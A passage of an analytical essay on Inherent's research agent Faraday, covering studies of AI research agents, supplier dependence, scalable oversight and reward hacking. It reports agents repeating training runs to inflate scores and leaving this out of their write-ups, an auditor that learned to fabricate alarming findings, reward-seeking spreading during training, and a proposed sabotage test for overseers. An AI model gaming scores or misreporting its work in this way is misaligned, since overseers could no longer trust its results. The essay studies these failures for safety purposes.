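They also can't show how Faraday would do on these tests. Replica's grading is closest to *PaperBench*'s, but a model writes Replica's rubrics and nobody who worked on the paper checks them. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* found that such rubrics tend to be generous. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) is more reassuring. When language models marked exam answers against an explicit rubric, differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge explained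 only 0.2%.

That finding may not apply to replications, so Inherent's choice of GPT-5.5 as judge may still matter. Lin also found that nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer it contained. Exam questions have an official answer. In Replica, the closest equivalent is the original figure, which the judge sees but the rubric's author doesn't, and a scaled-down experiment can be right without matching that figure. A new research question has no official answer, so there is less reason to expect different judges to agree on it.

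*ReplicationBench* assumes that an agent's ability to replicate expert work probably predicts how good and reliable it will be at similar open-ended work. Inherent is betting on the same assumption, which the paper didn't test. Agents have since become much better at replication, and the obvious check is whether they have also become better at new research.

### Two questions that nobody had published on

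Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

One question was about the "personas" a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a type of model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from its usual data. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, which Inherent also compared with Faraday, running in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the open web.

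The agent did all the engineering without human help, except for one bug in the harness. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed eleven collaborators beforehand, and nine expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent's early ideas were good, and the authors said these resembled their own first attempts, but it abandoned them too quickly. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. On the other question, it tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours using small or artificial tests, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

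Feedback didn't fix either project. The agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which found many of the flaws that the human graders later found and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But the reviewer listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, never by starting again. The agent finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

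Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The team discloses that several of its members were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement would come soon. The agent also had to hand in something, which may have pushed it towards writing up a negative result. Still, a second attempt at the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, failed in much the same way. It improved on the first by finding a real dataset to test on, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea properly.

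Falck and colleagues misread this study when they cite it as evidence that agents struggle with the scientific side of replication, because the agents had no paper to replicate. Kirgis and colleagues say that agents using open-source harnesses now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago, and contrast this with the results here, where new research was still poor. This counts against the idea that getting better at replication automatically makes agents better at new research, though those agents improved through general training rather than through practice at replication itself, as Faraday did.

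### Which of these failures could replication cure?

The best candidate explanation for part of Faraday's lead over Codex is that it keeps working when Codex would stop. Most agents on *ReplicationBench* stopped well before their six hours ran out, either claiming success or declaring the problem insurmountable. Kirgis and colleagues also mention that on PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small models, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. GPT-5.5 is the model behind Codex, so this supports the explanation. Persistence should be just as useful in new research.

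Both kinds of work also require the skill to run a strong enough experiment. Faraday repeated the materials experiment five times and showed the spread of results on the plot. Nguyen's agent needed more repetitions of this kind.

Deciding when to abandon an idea is different, because a replicator knows something that a discoverer doesn't. Suppose a quick test detects a real effect half the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If 95% of the claims in Replica are true, a claim that fails the test is still 91% likely to be true:

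(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.91

The agent should assume that it made a mistake and try again. A new idea might have a 20% chance of being right, and the same failed test would lower that to 12%. An agent that learned to keep trying on Replica could waste days on such ideas.

Better experiments narrow the gap. If a test detects 95% of real effects, a failure lowers the new idea's chance of being right to about 1%, and the agent can reasonably drop it. The agents in the study had no such tests and dropped ideas on evidence too weak to justify it, so some of Faraday's stubbornness might have helped them. But an agent also has to judge when to give up, and it can't learn that from a set of papers whose claims are nearly all true. Training on a mixture of true and false claims, which Falck and colleagues suggest for a larger version of Replica, would come closer to teaching that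 judgement.

Replication also doesn't require deciding whether the work amounts to an answer worth publishing, the decision the graders cared about most. In Replica, that was settled long ago, when the original paper came out and became well known.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more measurable test by the research group Epoch AI. The test was whether an agent could invent a way of training language models that worked as well as a recently published human method it had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method as a baseline, but no internet access.

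The result is the share of the human method's improvement that the agent's method achieves:

share = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower, and the 15% figure compares the methods after similar amounts of time. Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

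Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If luck shifts each run's score by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the average, which in the example above would look like 15% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye excluded gains of this kind. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its repeats in its write-up. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were.

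Kirgis and colleagues found no such inflation. Their agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results honestly. The difference may come from the task, since Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a number while the others were writing a paper. This weakly supports Inherent's suspicion that a fixed score encourages more gaming than a judge who reviews the whole attempt. The support is weak because the two studies used mostly different models, and neither trained the agents on its own scores.

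In the follow-up runs, newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test was closer to replication from memory than invention. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all with a partial, uncredited reconstruction of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of these models matched the original.

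Even when given the idea, these agents couldn't fully carry it out. Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them. This is the best outside evidence for Inherent's approach, because Faraday practises turning a paper's description into a working experiment. An agent that could do this reliably would get more out of every good idea, whoever had it. But it would still be some way from finding SDPO by itself, and the evidence comes from one method in one field.

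### Research inside the companies

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used evidence from daily work to estimate how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

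These tasks are mostly well defined, because a researcher has already decided they are worth doing. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of these two tasks, the overall rate would be 52%. Increasing the share of monitoring tasks to four-fifths would raise it to 68%, even if the agents had not improved.

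The agents usually failed at writing code to run models, which is engineering, but they could usually watch a training run and notice when something looked wrong, which takes a modest form of judgement. These results complicate the conclusion that agents can do the engineering but lack judgement. "Research judgement" may be several skills that improve at different speeds. A training task like Replica could then help with some of them, such as spotting a suspicious result, but not others.

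Accounts from inside OpenAI are mixed on how well agents choose ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, describes its system as a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, while people judge which ideas and results to pursue. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

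If Codex is starting to contribute research ideas without special training in replication, that is a problem for Inherent's pitch, because a small model trained to supervise Codex has to offer something that the next version of Codex won't have anyway. AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 are also a problem for the pitch. The account of Codex's ideas is second-hand and concerns one company's own product, so it can't show how good the ideas were.

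The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR judged that AI help probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no control group, and faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to vaguer ones. Anthropic estimates that by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's own work on developing AI, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad request, under supervision.

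Epoch AI also tried to automate its staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on tasks that included graphic design and planning research projects. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by one of Epoch AI's researchers. Planning research projects is much closer to what Inherent wants than graphic design is, and general-purpose models did fairly well on a mixture of tasks that included it.

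Newer models have overtaken Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the models that Faraday beat. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and GPT-6.2 Astra has followed since. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found in Opus 4.8 are therefore also those of an older model, and they plan to repeat their experiment with stronger ones. METR's November review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are also becoming more difficult to measure, so old results are going out of date while new ones are harder to get.

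### How to test the bet directly

An experiment on transfer has to change only the training. Inherent already has two of the agents it needs, the original Qwen model and Faraday, which use the same tools and copy of Codex. It could give both agents a set of unpublished research questions and have the researchers who did the original work rank the results without knowing which agent produced them. Inherent's test with imagined papers came closer to this than its other experiments, but Claude supplied the question and the expected answer.

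A third agent would make the result much easier to interpret. Faraday's training also taught it to direct Codex, manage an hour of work time and persist, and it might have learned those skills from any long task. To test this, Inherent could train another copy of Qwen for just as long on problems that a program can score, such as making a small model more accurate. If Faraday beat the original Qwen but only tied with this third agent, the improvement would be due to long practice rather than to replication.

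With 30 questions and three equally good agents, each would come first about ten times. Faraday would have to come first at least 15 times for luck to be an unlikely explanation, since an agent no better than the others would do that about 4% of the time. Ranking can also separate the agents when every paper deserves rejection, as both did for Kirgis and colleagues, while accept-or-reject decisions can't.

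The questions would have to be smaller than the ones in that study, because six days of work wouldn't fit in Faraday's running record, though questions that take up to eight hours would. Even at the same $3,000 per attempt, 90 attempts would cost $270,000, about half a percent of Inherent's seed round. Graders' time is the scarce resource. Each set of authors would have to read three papers closely, and Kirgis and colleagues managed only two papers in all because grading took days.

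Besides ranking the results, the authors could go through each agent's record and count how often it dropped a good idea or kept pursuing a bad one, since they would know from their own work which early ideas led somewhere. If replication teaches research judgement, Faraday should make fewer of both mistakes than the other two agents.

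## A small model directing a larger one: commercial dependence and safety

Faraday can benefit from a better coding model than the one it trained with. Falck and colleagues took the last version of Faraday that had worked only with GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's cheaper model, and tested it on the 68 held-out tasks with either GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.5 writing the code. Over four attempts per task, the average score was higher with GPT-5.5, although Faraday had no extra training to work with it.

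This suggests an attractive business. Inherent could train one supervisor in scientific judgement with a cheap coding model, then pair it with each new and better one. Falck and colleagues hope that the same supervisor can keep up with the best coding models for at least some time. In their blog post, they also expect the value of scientific judgement to "only increase" as coding agents advance.

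The test doesn't show this, because a better programmer should improve the results whoever directs it. What customers would pay for is the difference between a coding model working alone and the same model working under Faraday. These invented scores show how that difference could shrink:

| Coding model | Alone | With Faraday | Faraday's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.12 |
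| Current | 0.60 | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| Next | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |

The score with Faraday rises every time, as it did in Inherent's test, while the reason to buy Faraday disappears. The last row is possible, since GPT-5.5 did worse under the untrained Qwen model than by itself. Falck and colleagues report no score for GPT-5.4 mini working alone, so outsiders can't tell whether Faraday's contribution grew or shrank when the tool improved. Running GPT-5.4 mini alone four times on each held-out task, 272 attempts in all, would answer that question.

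Faraday's contribution will last if new models become better at coding but not at planning research. But OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do research too, and some of OpenAI's staff already credit Codex with useful ideas. If part of Faraday's lead comes from working longer before stopping, a supplier could train its next model to do the same.

Inherent could respond by improving the supervisor. Falck and colleagues say that it doesn't have to be smaller than the model it directs. They suggest starting from a model ten times the size, and also using one that can handle images, because the tasks revolve around figures. Either change would mean training the supervisor again, so Inherent would be updating it regularly instead of relying on one that keeps up by itself. Independence might still give Inherent an advantage, because it has a reason to build a supervisor that works equally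 well with Claude, which OpenAI has little reason to do. So far, though, Inherent has tested swapping the directed model only between two OpenAI models.

### What Inherent takes from other companies

Four companies supplied the models behind Faraday:

| Supplier | Models | Work for Inherent | When Inherent needs it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-27B | Starting point for Faraday | When it wants a newer base model |
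| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, in Codex | Writing Faraday's code; GPT-5.5 also judged the attempts | Every time Faraday runs |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Writing the rubrics | When it adds tasks |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Finding the figures and blacking them out | When it adds tasks |

Inherent depends on OpenAI more than on any other supplier, because Faraday can't do its job without a coding agent. Inherent would keep its copy of Qwen, its rubrics and its redacted papers whatever its suppliers did. But if OpenAI raised its prices or ended access, Inherent would have to switch to Claude Code or a model it could run itself, and test how well Faraday directs the replacement.

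Suppliers also limit what customers may build. Reuters (November 2026) reports in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict building competitors by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Faraday's model learned from its own attempts, which GPT-5.5 scored, rather than by imitating GPT-5.5's answers, so its training wasn't distillation in the usual sense. But GPT-5.5's scores and rubrics written by Claude are also outputs, so a broadly worded restriction could cover them.

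It's also debatable whether Faraday competes with its suppliers. Every run brings OpenAI some business, yet Inherent advertises the system as better than Codex and Claude at replicating research. The answer depends on the exact wording of the suppliers' terms and on any private agreement. Inherent named all the models in its paper, and there is no public sign that any supplier has objected or that Inherent has broken a supplier's terms.

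Using Qwen brings a political risk. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a report by their Republican chairmen on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to install and expensive to remove. They think models are harder to deal with, because one can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Faraday is an adapted and renamed Qwen, although Inherent doesn't hide its origin.

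Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their recommendations aren't law and wouldn't stop Inherent from selling Faraday in Britain. But if Congress adopted them and applied them to adapted models, Inherent could lose customers such as American government laboratories, or drug companies that wanted to use Faraday on federal contracts.

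Running the model on servers in Britain or America would address only part of the concern. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on American servers, and one powers an assistant for guests and hosts. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But they worry that a Chinese model may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss, and moving it to another server doesn't change its behaviour.

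Future supply is also uncertain. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. These measures could limit Inherent's choice of a successor to Qwen3.6, but they would not take away the copy it already has.

DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take six months. Inherent would have to repeat Faraday's training, because the numbers it added to Qwen fit only that model. Retraining would cost about $560,000 in OpenAI fees, assuming $10 per attempt, plus the processors to train the model itself. A company with $50m can afford that. Finding an equally good base model may be harder, since the chairmen say America has no open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese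 ones on price and performance.

### Did a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

Falck and colleagues also see a benefit for safety, writing that their results "demonstrate successful oversight of a more powerful model by a less powerful one". This refers to scalable oversight, the research problem of how to supervise AI when its work is too difficult or too extensive for the supervisor to check in full. For example, if a model writes 50,000 lines of code overnight, nobody can read them all in the morning, but a weaker, more trusted model might read them and pick out twenty lines for a person to examine.

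An overseer of this kind has to get good work out of the stronger model and notice bad work even when the stronger model conceals it. Inherent has decent evidence that Faraday can do the first. GPT-5.5 scored higher under Faraday than alone, and in the task on precise timing, Faraday stopped Codex from setting a network's connections by hand when it should have trained them.

We can learn little about the second job from that example, because Codex's shortcut was visible in the transcript it returned, and Codex changed course when Faraday told it to. Inherent has shown that Faraday can better direct a cooperative tool, but not that it can detect a deceptive one. Inherent also hasn't measured how often Faraday misses a shortcut.

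Inherent could test detection by secretly instructing Codex to sabotage some of its work and hide the fact. Codex might run an experiment once, then invent four more sets of results by adding random noise to the first. Suppose Faraday catches 60% of the sabotaged runs and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. If half the runs are sabotaged, 86% of its warnings are correct. If only one run in a hundred is sabotaged, Faraday catches 60 of the 100 bad runs in every 10,000 but also raises 990 false alarms. Fewer than 6% of its warnings are then correct, so an overseer needs a very low rate of false alarms to be useful when sabotage is rare.

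Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, for this second job. They hid instructions for an unwanted behaviour in a target model's prompt and had Haiku question the target to find the behaviour. After training, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Half of the training used targets with no unwanted behaviour to find, and including such targets was necessary to keep false alarms rare.

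This supports the idea that a small, specially trained model can oversee larger ones. But Rosu and Wang point to an earlier test, AuditBench, in which the auditing systems that AI companies use largely failed against models trained to resist them. Their own auditor also did well on AuditBench's targets, though that doesn't show it would catch a model that had learned to deceive on its own.

Falck and colleagues mention another advantage of Faraday. Inherent runs the model itself, so it can read all of Faraday's written reasoning, whereas OpenAI doesn't expose GPT-5.5's. Someone checking an experiment can see why Faraday chose it, but can't see the reasoning behind the code, which is where the shortcut in the timing task arose. The judge receives a full record of each attempt. If that record includes Faraday's reasoning, training could teach the model to write reasoning that the judge rates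 highly, which would make that reasoning less reliable as evidence.

### Reward hacking and the wish to please a judge

Falck and colleagues also hope that reward hacking will be rarer with a judge that looks back over each whole attempt, because such a judge is a moving target. Inherent's judge is less of a moving target than this suggests, because Claude wrote each rubric before training began and one model, GPT-5.5, applied it to all of the roughly 218 attempts at that task. Faraday never saw the rubric, but it could learn from the scores what the judge rewarded. Its instructions also tell it that the write-up is graded, that fabricated results will score zero and that the judge "can only credit work it can see".

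Rosu and Wang's first two attempts show that judging an investigation afterwards isn't enough. They rewarded the auditor first for how concerning its findings were, and then for correctly finding the planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. Inherent's judge scores each attempt separately, as in the versions that failed, but it has more to check against because it can run the code and see the original figure.

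Falck and colleagues say Faraday's scientific rigour suggests that their approach helps. Their examples are encouraging, but on average the judge rated Faraday no more honest than Claude. A proper test would train a second copy of Qwen on the same tasks with a fixed score, such as the distance between the two curves, and have people count how often each model cheated.

A model may also acquire a more general tendency than any one trick. Researchers use "reward-seeking" for a model that cares about whatever produces its reward, such as the grader's approval, more than about the task itself. Nobody has to reward this tendency directly for it to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. If each attempt left copies in proportion to its score, then

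change in the trait's share = (covariance of score and trait) / average score

Suppose half of Faraday's attempts include a note on what the judge will reward. Those attempts score 0.74 on average and the others 0.66, so the overall average is 0.70. The covariance between including a note and the score is 0.5 × 0.74 − 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.02. Dividing by 0.70 gives 0.029, so the share of attempts with a note rises from 50% to about 53% in one round. The notes needn't have caused the higher scores, since careful attempts may include them more often.

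Real training doesn't copy attempts in this way, but the equation closely matched what happened when the researchers trained a very simple model with GRPO, the method that Inherent adapted for Faraday. A trait became more common if it went with higher rewards and rarer if it went with lower ones, even though the reward didn't measure the trait itself. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts couldn't spread.

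Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures spread a trait. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. This is a concern for Inherent because Falck and colleagues want many more tasks, and more varied ones.

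Faraday's numbers show how this could happen. With 242 tasks and 52,720 attempts, a trick that helps on only one task has about 218 chances to earn a reward. If Inherent spread the same number of attempts over 36,000 tasks, its estimate of what the big conferences could supply in a year, the trick would have one or two chances. A strategy that helps on every task, such as working out what the judge wants, would still have all 52,720.

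Careful science is another, though, so varied training could strengthen that too. Careful science and reward-seeking lead to different behaviour only where the judge is wrong, as with the boosting rubric that takes marks off a sound method. More variety therefore makes the judge's accuracy more important, but it doesn't by itself mean that Faraday will become a reward-seeker.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, made a similar prediction using a simple mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The variety needed roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

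Experiments on real language models have had mixed results. In "Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates", Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In "Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?", vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, because Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways. Inherent has saved versions of Faraday from throughout its training, so it could run this test too.

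A small change to Faraday's training may also help. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a model with 5% of its training data devoted to exercises in good behaviour did better on 44 of 53 outside tests than one trained without them, using the same total computing. It also hacked rewards less. The exercises might not work as well for hour-long research tasks, but trying them would take only four of the 80 attempts in each step of Faraday's training, if the share were also 5%.

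### Keeping people in charge of a self-improving lab

These questions matter more for Inherent than for a company that only sells a research tool, because Inherent wants its AI to help build the AI's next version. Index Ventures describes Inherent's planned system as people working with "self-improving AI". In August, Falck and colleagues promised to do this while "firmly keeping humans in the loop", and said they were investigating how their methods could help with oversight and reward hacking.

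Inherent hasn't explained which decisions need a person. Someone might approve every experiment, or might only read a summary once a week. No one could check everything. One step late in training involved 80 attempts of about 50 turns each, or about 4,000 turns. At a minute per turn, a person would need about 67 hours to read them, and the training had 659 steps. People at Inherent must therefore rely on samples, summaries or other AI models, so it matters whether Faraday can detect concealed faults.

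In the paper's ethics statement, Falck and colleagues acknowledge that automating science could help malicious people and "increase the dangers associated with misaligned AI systems", meaning systems that pursue aims their makers didn't intend. For the August experiments, they chose computer-based tasks that they judged unlikely to cause harm, limited Faraday's time and computing power, and gave it no laboratory equipment. They also want people to keep practising replication and to inspect the results of agents like Faraday.

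Those are sensible precautions for an agent that draws graphs for an hour, but some are already loosening. Faraday had internet access throughout, and in the larger experiments it could have up to eight hours and eight powerful processors. One training task was to recreate a figure from the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. Faraday built a small version of the paper's self-improvement process, including an archive of altered agents. There's little danger in doing this for an hour on part of one chip, but a lab that wants AI to improve AI will eventually want to do it on a larger scale.

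Inherent doesn't appear to have published a safety policy. Its August announcement links to its research, job advertisements and a privacy policy. Becoming a public benefit corporation and taking money from safety-minded funders may influence its decisions, but outsiders still don't know when it would refuse to give Faraday more access. A short policy could specify which tests a new version must pass before it works on its successor, who may stop a run, and what the company would do if it found that Faraday had misled its staff. This would be worth having before the AI does a large share of the work, because it is easier to agree to a pause before a run is under way.

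AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to find faults before the next version arrives. Faults could also carry over between versions. If Faraday learned to favour experiments that impress the judge, and Inherent used it to design the next training tasks, the next model might learn the same preference, even while staff saw scores rise.

Some researchers think automation could make AI safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in a language model, including deception and flattery. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested each one in about 30 minutes on a single H200 GPU. Their best methods reduced the faults, including on tests they hadn't trained for, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.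 These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

If agents can do this, slowing down all automated research would also delay some useful safety work. Faraday might be able to help with that work, since many safety papers report computer experiments it could try to replicate. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can already measure, partly because this makes the work safer to automate. They cite an argument that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks that people find hard to judge, where mistakes can go unnoticed. Inherent is training Faraday for tasks without a fixed test, so the company can't rely on the same safeguard.
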